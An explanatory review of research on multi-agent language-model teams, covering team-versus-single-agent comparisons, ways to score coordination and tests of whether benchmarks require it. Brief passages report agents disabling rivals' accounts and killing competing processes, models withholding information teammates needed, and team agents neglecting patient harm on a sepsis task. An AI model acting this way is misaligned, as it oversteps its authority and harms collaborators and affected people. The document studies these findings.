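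Extra computation can't explain the coordinators' success, because they use fewer tokens than the team. In one pass through MAMUBench, an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together. But a coordinator isn't always a realistic alternative, because users may not want to give one agent all their private information.

Sometimes agents' instructions conflict so badly that one agent couldn't carry them all out either. Comparing the team with a single agent then makes no sense, and it is more useful to measure how the agents handle the conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each had to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly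 killed competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled.

### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also finish its work but make a worse decision than one agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

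The two goals are incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore have to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. In the team version, a manager divides the program into eight parts and assigns each to a different programming agent, and these eight agents can't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

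In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other four models had gaps of 12–17 points. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. In a regression across models, a single agent's advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

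This is strong evidence for the sepsis task, but the model judge that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's final result. That could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. For the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The remedies provide a more direct test. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams into the range of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, only the Opus 4.6 team remained clearly behind, by 8 points.

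An ordinary performance score could have made these teams look better than the single agent, because catching fewer cases costs less. Comparison with the single agent shows that splitting the work changed the decision. Calling the new decision worse requires a separate judgment, and here a missed case means a death. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

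### When five agents do the work of many more

The best evidence for teams comes from tasks where agents can make separate attempts and share what they learn. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* using ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. They chose the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, which leaves little room for a team to improve.

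The agents had no assigned roles. They wrote findings, failures and scores to shared files and could adopt an approach that had clearly worked better. A team succeeded if any member finished the game. The comparison was with the best of k independent agents, each with the same number of game actions as a team member. If single agents succeeded in s of n trials, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

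1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. On a game called FT09, single agents won 6 of 64 trials, so five independent agents would have a 39.9% chance. Teams of five won every time.

Across 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6% and teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 1.4% and 2.2% for equal numbers of independent agents. It would take 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five. Park and colleagues summarise this as k communicating agents performing as well as 4k independent ones.

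The exact multiples depend heavily on a few wins by single agents. The published rates imply that single agents won two other games once each in 64 trials and never won the remaining 22. If they had won each of those two games twice, 21 independent agents would have matched the team of five instead of 33. If they had won neither, no number of independent agents would have been enough. The benefit of working as a team is much more certain. On a game called LP85, single agents failed all 64 trials, while teams of five won 65% of theirs.

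Teams also did better on longer research tasks. When agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular shapes into a rectangle, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883, using the same total agent-hours. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most other pieces, but its version was slow. A second agent rebuilt it to run fast enough to search properly, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls. The agents depended on one another's discoveries, but a failed attempt by one didn't damage another's work.

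Anthropic found a more ambiguous gain when it asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core parts of the code, where the independent agents were told to look. Within those core parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's lead may therefore come from its freedom to choose where to search.

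### How far does the job divide?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compares the widest range of tasks. Its first version covered 180 combinations of model, task set and team design, and a revision covered 260. The four team designs ranged from agents that never communicate to a central manager whose workers also contact each other directly. The table shows the relative difference between each team design's success rate and a single agent's.

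| Tasks | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents can study sales, costs and market data separately and combine the results. In the crafting tasks, each step changes the materials available for the next. A single agent making a diorite wall looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The team divided this task among three agents, though only the crafting agent's work was necessary. One of the others researched the recipe, and the other checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

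The −70% needs careful interpretation because it comes from the design without communication. In that design, the harness joined the agents' outputs without picking the best one, so it lacked the main advantage of independent attempts. The small differences in software repair and command-line work are also uncertain, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is at most a loose tendency, and their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. In their results, a single agent scored 63% on office work, but one team design still did better. In CooperBench, Qwen3-Coder succeeded alone only 22% of the time, but working in a pair still cut its successes by more than a third.

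To test work that is harder to divide cleanly, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. As the swarms grew, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their proposed changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and substantial code sharing. All the games were bad. The experiment shows how agents handled dependencies, but it had no solo baseline, so it doesn't show whether a single agent would have built a better game.

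### Can the agents see which result is better?

Sharing helps most when agents can check an idea before adopting it. When one agent completes a level in ARC-AGI-3 or gets a higher packing score, the whole team knows which approach to build on. Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents get less reliable feedback on partial solutions.

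Without such feedback, a group can settle on the wrong answer even when its members have all the necessary facts between them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

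CooperBench agents had a similar problem because neither could run the merged program while working. If one agent wrongly reported that a feature was finished, its partner had no way to check. Letting agents test their combined code as they work would show how much of the loss comes from this lack of feedback.

### Which budget stays equal?

Differences in computation can bias the comparison for or against teams. Kim and colleagues set the same maximum number of steps for a team and a single agent, so each team member got fewer. This is fair to the person paying, but it puts teams at a disadvantage on tasks that need one long chain of steps. Teams also tended to use more of their allowance. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that teams with a central manager completed less than a third as many tasks per token as single agents. Some of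 the teams' gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

Park and colleagues instead gave every agent a full budget of actions. Their teams used almost twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But to match the team of five, independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. Independent agents did better at first, until each had used about 400,000 output tokens.

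On LP85, a single agent with five times the usual action budget peaked at a success rate of 10%, far below the 65% reached by the team, whose members each had enough actions to explore the game. When the researchers divided one agent's budget among five teammates, the team never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total.

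## How can teamwork be scored separately from the result?

Comparing a team with a solo baseline shows whether splitting the work helped, but not whether the members of a successful team worked together. Suppose each of two three-agent teams must make a magic staff. This takes five steps: cutting two logs, turning each log into four sticks, and combining five of the sticks with a bead.

- In the relay team, a lumberjack cuts both logs and hands them over, a woodworker makes the sticks and hands those over, and a wizard makes the staff.
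- In the solo team, one agent has all the skills and does every step while the other two wander around.

If each step takes one round, the solo team needs five rounds and the relay team needs seven because of its two hand-overs. Both end up with one staff, so a program that checks the result passes both. If the score also rewards speed, the solo team scores higher.

### What other measures show

Suppose every agent takes one action per round, and waiting counts as an action. The relay team then takes 21 actions in total, and the solo team takes 15.

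| Measure | Relay team | Solo team |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 100% | 100% |
| Progress checks passed | 100% | 100% |
| Milestone KPI | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Number of messages | Any number | Any number |
| Model judge's rating | Depends on what the judge sees | Depends on what the judge sees |
| Evenness of useful actions (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0 |
| Share of all actions that helped | 7/21 = 33% | 5/15 = 33% |
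| Agents the team couldn't do without | 3 | 1 |

Progress checks can distinguish a team that nearly finished from one that barely started, but not these two teams, because both finished. MultiAgentBench's milestone KPI depends on who contributed, but it can't distinguish them either, because each milestone (logs, sticks, staff) has one contributor in both teams. ALEM's Coord.% scores joint tasks separately, which only works if the game's designers have included such tasks.

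Message counts are hard to interpret. The relay team can work together without messages if everyone knows the recipe, while the solo team's idle members can send many messages without helping. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), letting agents message each other did not change two models' scores beyond noise and lowered a third model's by 4.4–7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results. A low count may mean that agents have nothing to ask or that they are ignoring requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld information their teammates needed, although sharing it carried no penalty and they had been told to maximise the group's success.

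The content and timing of messages are more informative than their number. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) sorts parts of messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments, because two teams can get the same communication rating when one mostly argues and the other mostly makes proposals. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) also records every file that agents read or write, since much of the coordination in programming happens through files. A similar record of the staff task would show two hand-overs in the relay team and none in the solo team.

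To measure how evenly agents contribute, Chu and colleagues used normalised entropy in MASBench's resource game:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N) / log₂ N,

where pᵢ is agent i's share of the total contribution. H is 1 if all agents contribute equally and 0 if one agent contributes everything. The relay team's useful actions divide into shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, which gives 0.91. But Chu and colleagues count only the resources that each agent deposits in a warehouse. If only the finished staff counted, the wizard would get all the credit and the relay team would also score 0. Evenness doesn't require coordination either, since two cooks in separate kitchens score 1 if they serve the same number of soups.

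*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check the hand-overs between agents. It spreads more than 100,000 tools across a network in which agents can contact only their neighbours. Each tool's output depends on a secret key, so an agent can't guess the output and has to get it from the tool's owner. The collaboration score averages three things: whether agents queried the remote tools they needed, whether the results came back, and whether the agents used them correctly. A team that fails the task can still get credit for the first two.

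Cheng and colleagues report results separately for tasks that need remote tools, because an agent that already has every tool doesn't need to collaborate. By these rules, the relay team would get full marks and the solo team's run wouldn't count. But the designers must know in advance which hand-overs a task needs, which is much harder in an open-ended game.

### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge that reads the complete log could detect that two agents did nothing. If it is given only the task and the finished staff, it cannot tell the teams apart, and a careless evaluation might not reveal this limitation.

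*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated the problem using a single customer-service agent. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one error into each, such as paying a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. Four of the six error types left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these errors, depending on the type, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often. When the same model checked every step, it caught all errors of these four types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run. Researchers could test judges of teamwork in a similar way, by showing them relay and solo runs with identical results.

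Several studies have compared judges with people. They often report κ (kappa), which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *CoEvoke* (2026), five experts gave 240 ratings to runs in which agents checked and corrected one another's work. The judge's collaboration grade, from A to D, matched the expert's 83.8% of the time, with a weighted κ of 0.78. But an estimated 93% of the runs in the full dataset deserved an A. This is unsurprising because the researchers designed the dataset to bring out checking and repair, but such uniformly high grades make it hard to rank teams.

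Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, asked yes-or-no questions about conversations between two agents that each had half of a puzzle:

- Did every claim come from information one of the agents had stated?
- Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact?
- Did the agents combine both halves before answering?
- Did the partner recalculate the answer before accepting it?

The judge agreed with the majority of four experts at a κ of 0.67–0.73 on the first three questions and 0.51 on the last. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.69, so part of the judge's apparent error probably comes from unclear cases that people also disagree on.

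The evidence is weaker on who contributed what, the question that matters most for the relay and solo teams. In *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and education researchers rated ten student discussions on seven aspects of collaboration. The overall rank correlation between their ratings was 0.70. This figure pools all seven aspects, so a judge can do fairly well just by scoring conflict handling lower than group atmosphere, as the researchers did. The average correlation within each aspect was about 0.60. For individual contributions it was 0.475, which isn't statistically significant with ten discussions, even though the researchers agreed with one another better on this aspect than on most. Agents' discussions may also be easier or harder to rate than students'.

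Changing the judge model doesn't always change the conclusions. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), three different judges ranked seven set-ups for healthcare tasks in the same order, though one of the set-ups was an oracle, so some of the differences may have been easy to see. The results also depend on what the judge rates. *CRAFT* (2026) found that ratings of whether the messages together contained enough information distinguished successful turns from failed ones, but ratings of individual messages didn't. Rating each agent's communication separately can therefore miss whether the team has the information it needs.

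### AgentWorld

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid general ratings by asking a judge only which actions caused the team's success. Their benchmark runs in an open-source online role-playing game. Five people wrote 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places. In one task, eight agents spread over three regions must gather wood and ore and make a pickaxe. The staff recipe comes from another task, although in that task the skills are divided so that no agent can do everything.

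A single tool call carries out a whole activity, such as finding a monster, fighting it and collecting what it leaves behind, so skill at the base task should matter less. Agents take turns, making one tool call each per round. They can't see one another's observations or past actions, so they coordinate only through chat. Each task has a limit of 25 to 55 rounds and its own program that checks whether the team succeeded.

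Gemini 3 Flash did best of the four main models and completed 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B only 20%. All four are small or older models, so the results don't show how the best current ones would do. Message counts were again a poor guide to how many tasks a model completed. GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 messages per task and Gemini only 11.0, while DeepSeek sent the fewest, 7.5, and did worst.

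Gemini's success rate was 54.3% with a normal team, 22.9% with a team that couldn't chat, and 28.6% with a single agent that had all the roles and items. These percentages match counts out of 35 tasks, so Shu and colleagues probably ran the comparisons on a smaller set. The single-agent result is harder to interpret than the chat result because the single agent seems to have had far fewer actions, since a team gets one per member in each round. The drop without chat is good evidence that messages helped these teams succeed, but it is an average and doesn't measure whether a particular team divided its work well.

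### Tracing success back to its causes

Shu and colleagues' measure for individual runs is Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE). It works backwards from the result:

1. GPT-4.1, the judge, reads the log and picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
2. Starting with the last round, it decides which actions enabled an action already on the list. It adds these to the list.
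3. It repeats this for each earlier round until it reaches the first.
4. CCE is the number of actions on the list divided by the number of all actions by all agents.

For the relay team, the trace leads from the staff to the hand-over of the sticks, then to the sticks, the hand-over of the logs and the logs. In the example that Shu and colleagues give from the real staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so

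CCE = 12/27 = 44.4%.

Messages count as actions and can contribute. Waiting also counts as an action, which lowers the score unless the judge decides that it helped.

Shu and colleagues argue that these yes-or-no decisions are more reproducible than ratings from 1 to 5, but they didn't have a judge give general ratings to the same runs, so the claim is untested. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 decisions (κ = 0.64), and two judge models agreed with each other about equally well. This is respectable but lower than the 0.78 that *CoEvoke* reports for a general grade, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

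### How much of the score is success?

A failed task gets a CCE of zero, whatever the agents did. A model's average CCE is therefore its success rate multiplied by its average CCE on the tasks it completed. Dividing the published average by the success rate removes the effect of success. The last three columns below give the results for three judges.

| Model | Success rate | Published CCE (GPT-4.1) | CCE ÷ success: GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama-4 Maverick |
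|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

With the main judge, GPT-4.1, most of the gap between the models disappears. Gemini's published CCE is about 2.6 times DeepSeek's, and so is its success rate. On tasks they completed, the two models' scores are almost identical. (The paper gives its own figures for completed tasks for the other three models, and they match the calculation to within 0.01.)

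This also affects how to interpret one of the paper's main findings, that less than a third of actions contributed to success even for the best model, Gemini. On the tasks Gemini completed, about three-fifths of its actions contributed. The overall figure is lower because every action in the 48% of tasks it failed scores zero, including actions that brought the team close to its goal.

Shu and colleagues report that all three judges rank the models in the same order, which they take as evidence that the metric is robust. But success rates largely determine that order, and the judges don't affect them. When the scores are divided by success rate, the order depends on the judge. Claude Haiku comes first with GPT-4.1 but third with Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek comes first with Llama-4 Maverick but last with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's conclusion that Claude Haiku wastes the fewest actions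 when it succeeds therefore doesn't hold for every judge.

Each model also completed a different set of tasks. DeepSeek completed only 20, which were probably easier on average than Gemini's 52, and easy tasks may give a model fewer chances to waste effort. Comparing the models only on tasks that all four completed would be fairer.

CCE may still detect large differences. Shu and colleagues also tested Muse-Glimmer-30B, which had a success rate of 38%, slightly higher than GPT-5 Mini's, but a CCE of only 0.128, or about 0.34 when divided by its success rate. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for Gemma 4 26B, based on provisional results. However, Muse-Glimmer's runs averaged 41.65 rounds, above the average limit of 38, so they may have used different settings. Extra rounds would lower CCE by adding actions after the useful work was finished.

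### Does a high share mean good teamwork?

According to Shu and colleagues, a CCE of about 1/N, where N is the number of agents, means that only one agent contributed. The solo team scores 1/3, which fits this interpretation. But the relay team also scores 1/3, even though all three agents were necessary, because only one of them could do something useful at a time. A perfect relay of 20 agents, with one useful action per round, would score 1/20.

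The order in which agents take their turns can also affect the score. In AgentWorld, an agent can use an item in the same round a teammate hands it over, if its turn comes after the teammate's. If the lumberjack, the woodworker and the wizard act in that order, the relay takes five rounds and CCE rises to 7/15, or 47%, although the division of labour is the same.

A team can also score 100% on CCE without any coordination. If three agents must collect 15 logs and each cuts five without wasting a step, every action contributes, just as it would if they were playing three separate games. CCE measures how little effort a successful team wasted, which only partly reflects coordination.

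Shu and colleagues define a useful second measure, the share of each agent's own actions that contributed. It is 43%, 43% and 14% in the relay team, and 100%, 0% and 0% in the solo team. Their results tables include only the team-level figure. Reporting the individual shares would also come closer to *TeamBench*'s recommendation to check whether each added agent does distinct work. The shares still wouldn't show that the three log cutters work independently, because each cutter would score 100%. To detect this, researchers could count the links in the causal trace that run from one agent to another. The relay team has such links at both hand-overs, while the solo team and the log cutters have none.

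Scouting and backup are harder to score. The judge is instructed to be inclusive and to count actions that move an agent to a needed place or pass on helpful information, so a scout that finds ore and reports it contributes. But searching an empty valley doesn't enable any later event, even if someone had to check it.

Suppose ore is equally likely to be in either of two valleys, and each of two scouts has time to search only one. If the scouts split up, they always find the ore, but only half of their search actions lead to it. If they stay together, they fail half the time, but when they succeed, an inclusive judge may count both searches as leading to the ore. Both strategies then have an average CCE of 50% for the search, although splitting up succeeds twice as often. Dividing CCE by the success rate makes this worse, because scouts who stay together then appear to waste nothing.

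It is similarly hard to score a healer that stands by during a fight in which nobody needs healing. The judge may or may not count its actions as helpful, and the final log alone isn't enough to determine which is right. The healer's value depends on how often the fight would have gone badly.

### Running the task again without an agent

A more direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove the agent, rerun the task and compare the results. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same method for single actions.

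If nobody else can do a relay team member's job, removing that member leaves the team without a staff, whereas removing an idle member of the solo team does not affect the result. Rerunning the task many times can also show the healer's value, because some fights will go badly.

Removing an agent can understate its contribution when another agent can take over its work. If the woodworker can also cut logs, removing the lumberjack may not change the result, even though the lumberjack did useful work. Removal also changes what the remaining agents read and respond to, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out, so it measures the effect of an agent's presence rather than the value of a particular message. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same model choose again at one step, lets the run continue and compares the range of results. This requires an environment that researchers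 can safely reset.

Asking a judge to imagine the rerun takes less computation than running it. A prompt in *Agents that Matter* (2026) asks whether a task would still succeed if certain agents were ignored. Early results on the related problem of finding what caused a team's failure are a reason for caution. *Causal Agent Replay* cites an accuracy of about 14% for judges that had to name the exact step, a figure from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Judges in that study were better at naming the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at naming the step when they read it gradually. CCE's judge works through one round at a time, which may suit it to finding steps, but the 14% figure is a poor guide to its errors because the models are newer and the question is different.

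AgentWorld's programs could score real reruns without a judge. The main obstacle is the number of runs required. For a ten-agent team, removing each member once takes ten extra runs, and testing every possible combination of members takes 1,024. Repeating runs to average out chance would add more.

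## How can one tell whether a benchmark really requires coordination?

A team can do well on a benchmark without any member having to respond to the others. The clearest example is SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark that multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers used for years to compare methods. By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most of its maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agents needed to observe the battlefield at all.

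### Soldiers that don't look

In one experiment, teams were trained with each soldier knowing only its own identity number and the current time step. Such a policy is called open-loop because nothing that happens in the battle can change what the soldier does. On several maps, these teams did as well as teams with normal observations. On others they won less often, but a memorised sequence of actions was still enough to win many battles. They failed completely on only four maps.

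This was possible because SMAC had little randomness. If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, a fixed sequence of actions for each soldier can work as well as any other strategy. The soldiers still have to concentrate their fire, so their actions depend on one another. But the learning algorithm can find these sequences during training, so no soldier has to notice what its teammates are doing during the test.

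SMACv2 randomizes the soldiers' types and starting positions in every battle. Open-loop teams, which act without observing the battle, could no longer learn a good policy on any map. This shows that soldiers now have to observe the battle, but not that they have to coordinate, since a lone soldier in a random battle would have to observe it too. Ellis and colleagues therefore also defined *meaningful* partial observability, which requires that one agent observe something that matters for another agent's choice and that the other agent can neither see nor infer.

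Soldiers in the original SMAC missed little important information because they could see farther than they could shoot. In a harder version of SMACv2, the first soldier to spot an enemy continues to see it, but each teammate can see that enemy only with probability p. With p = 1, teams of six came close to solving some of the battles against five enemies. With p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Only the soldiers' information changed, so the missing information clearly mattered. However, the soldiers couldn't send messages and could reveal what they saw only through their movements. The low scores therefore don't show how well agents that can talk would share such information.

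### Dependence in bits

Win rates can show that a team needs information, but not how its members depend on one another. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another:

I(X; Y) = sum over all x and y of p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Suppose two agents each go left or right. They always pick opposite sides, and each of the two arrangements occurs half the time. Each agent alone also goes left half the time, so

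I = ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

Seeing one agent's choice removes all doubt about the other's. If each agent instead flips its own coin, each of the four combinations has probability ¼. Every logarithm is then log₂ (¼ / ¼) = 0, so the agents' choices share 0 bits of information.

Perfect coordination can also score 0. If one agent always goes left and the other always goes right, they never collide, but neither choice varies, so there is nothing to predict. Conversely, two drivers who stop at the same red light and go when it turns green can score above 0 because their actions share information, although neither driver affects the other.

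Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y ∣ Z), accounts for the influence of the traffic light. It measures how much knowing X improves a prediction of Y for someone who already knows Z. Given the colour of the light, the mutual information between the two drivers' actions is 0 bits.

### The five measures

In the formulas below, τᵢ is everything agent i observed and did up to the previous step, oᵢ is what it observes now, and aᵢ is what it does now. J is a team's average score.

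| Measure | Formula | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | J(with memory) − J(without memory) | Remembering improves the score | The current observation is enough, or the learning method couldn't use memory |
| History-action relevance | I(τᵢ; aᵢ ∣ oᵢ) | An agent's past affects what it does now | The agent mostly reacts to what it sees |
| Private information flow | I(τᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ ∣ τⱼ, oⱼ) | What i knows helps predict j's action beyond what j knows | j's own information predicts its action just as well |
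| Same-moment action coupling | I(aᵢ; aⱼ ∣ oᵢ, oⱼ) | Simultaneous choices fit together in ways that current observations don't explain | The agents choose separately, or their roles never vary |
| Directed action information | Average over all steps of I(τᵢ; aⱼ ∣ τⱼ) | i's past helps predict j's next action, perhaps because j responds to i | j's own past predicts its action just as well |

Tessera and colleagues divide each information measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action, which puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

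Three small games from MPE, a suite in which agents are particles on a plane, illustrate how the measures vary with the task. In the first, a speaker that can't move knows which landmark is the target and must direct a listener there through a narrow message channel. This game had the highest directed action information, above 0.15. In the second, agents must spread out over different landmarks without messages, and history-action relevance and private information flow were highest. In the third, two agents can tell each other their goals through a wider channel at every step, so they had little reason to remember anything, and history-action relevance was only about 0.06. The learning method was the same in all three games, so the differences came from what each agent knew and how it could share that information.

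### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues then trained agents with two standard learning methods, with and without memory, in 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. To allow for estimation error, they shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and recalculated the measures. A scenario met a criterion if the real value exceeded the average for the shuffled data. The memory criterion also required a statistically significant gain in score.

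| Benchmark | Memory improves score | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
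| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked v2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 (43%) | 26 of 37 (70%) | 24 of 37 (65%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

(SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC. In MaBrax, several agents each control part of one robot's body.)

Agents needed memory for high scores in only 43% of the 37 scenarios, although history-action relevance exceeded its baseline in all of them. Many agents therefore used past information in their decisions without benefiting from it. MPE was the only suite to meet all four criteria in every scenario, but it has only three scenarios, so this was easier to achieve than in Overcooked v2, which has 11.

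The memory result doesn't show whether a task requires coordination, because a task can require one without the other. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, the median difference between agents with and without memory was zero, even though neither cook can serve a soup alone. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they can coordinate by watching each other. A single agent exploring a maze, by contrast, needs memory but has nobody to coordinate with.

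A benchmark can also lack a type of coupling because of its rules. Hanabi's players take turns, so they have little opportunity for same-moment coupling, but one player's action still helps predict the other's next one. Surprisingly, private information flow appeared in two-thirds of the original SMAC maps and the same share of the SMACv2-style ones. The redesign may not have made teammates' knowledge matter more, though this is weak evidence because there were only three newer maps.

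### How far to trust the measures

All these measures describe what trained agents did, but a task may allow or require other behaviour. In Hanabi, for example, the agents failed to make good use of memory, but a better learning method might succeed. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the measures as diagnostic tools rather than pass-or-fail tests.

The criteria are also lenient. If there is no real dependence and errors are equally likely to be high or low, an estimate will exceed the shuffled average about half the time. A scenario counts as showing dependence if just one agent meets the criteria under one training method, so each scenario has several chances to qualify by error. The audit is therefore stronger evidence when it finds no dependence than when it finds some.

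A more basic problem with private information flow is that its true value is zero for any agents that choose their actions separately. In the formal model, each agent acts only on its own information, so j's action depends only on τⱼ, oⱼ and chance. Given exact knowledge of τⱼ and oⱼ, i's information doesn't help predict that action. Positive values must therefore come from imperfect estimation. Shuffling doesn't correct this error, because it also breaks the link between j's actions and j's own history.

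The estimates may still be a rough guide. They exceeded the baseline in one of five Overcooked layouts but in nine of 11 in Overcooked v2, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. However, the size of an estimate doesn't measure how much information passes between agents. Directed action information avoids this problem by leaving out oⱼ, the observation through which agent j can find out what agent i has just done.

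Even a correct value above zero doesn't prove that i influences j. If i walks past a landmark shortly before j reaches it, i's past may help predict j's next move even though j never reacts to i. Changing i's behaviour and watching j would be a more direct test.

### Why text makes this harder

Mutual information is easy to estimate when agents have few options. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) estimates it by counting how often each of one agent's messages coincides with each of the other agent's actions. With ten messages and five actions, the table of counts has 50 entries, and a few thousand steps are enough to fill it.

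Language-model agents almost never see the same long history twice. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin for each of 100 moves, and a different text precedes every flip. Each text then appears to predict its flip perfectly, so estimating by counting how much information the texts give about the flips yields 1 bit, when the true value is 0. Shuffling the flips and counting again also yields 1 bit. Comparing the two estimates avoids a false positive here, but it would also miss a real dependence.

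In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether their total is too high or too low. If they all react to "too low" in the same way, they overshoot together, so they need to settle into different roles.

Riedl classified each guess as low or high relative to an equal share of the target and compared the results with shuffled data. Even groups with plain instructions showed dependence over time, but their members' guesses weren't well aligned with the goal. When agents had personas and were told to think about what others might do, their groups showed stable, complementary roles. Dependence between agents therefore isn't necessarily useful coordination.

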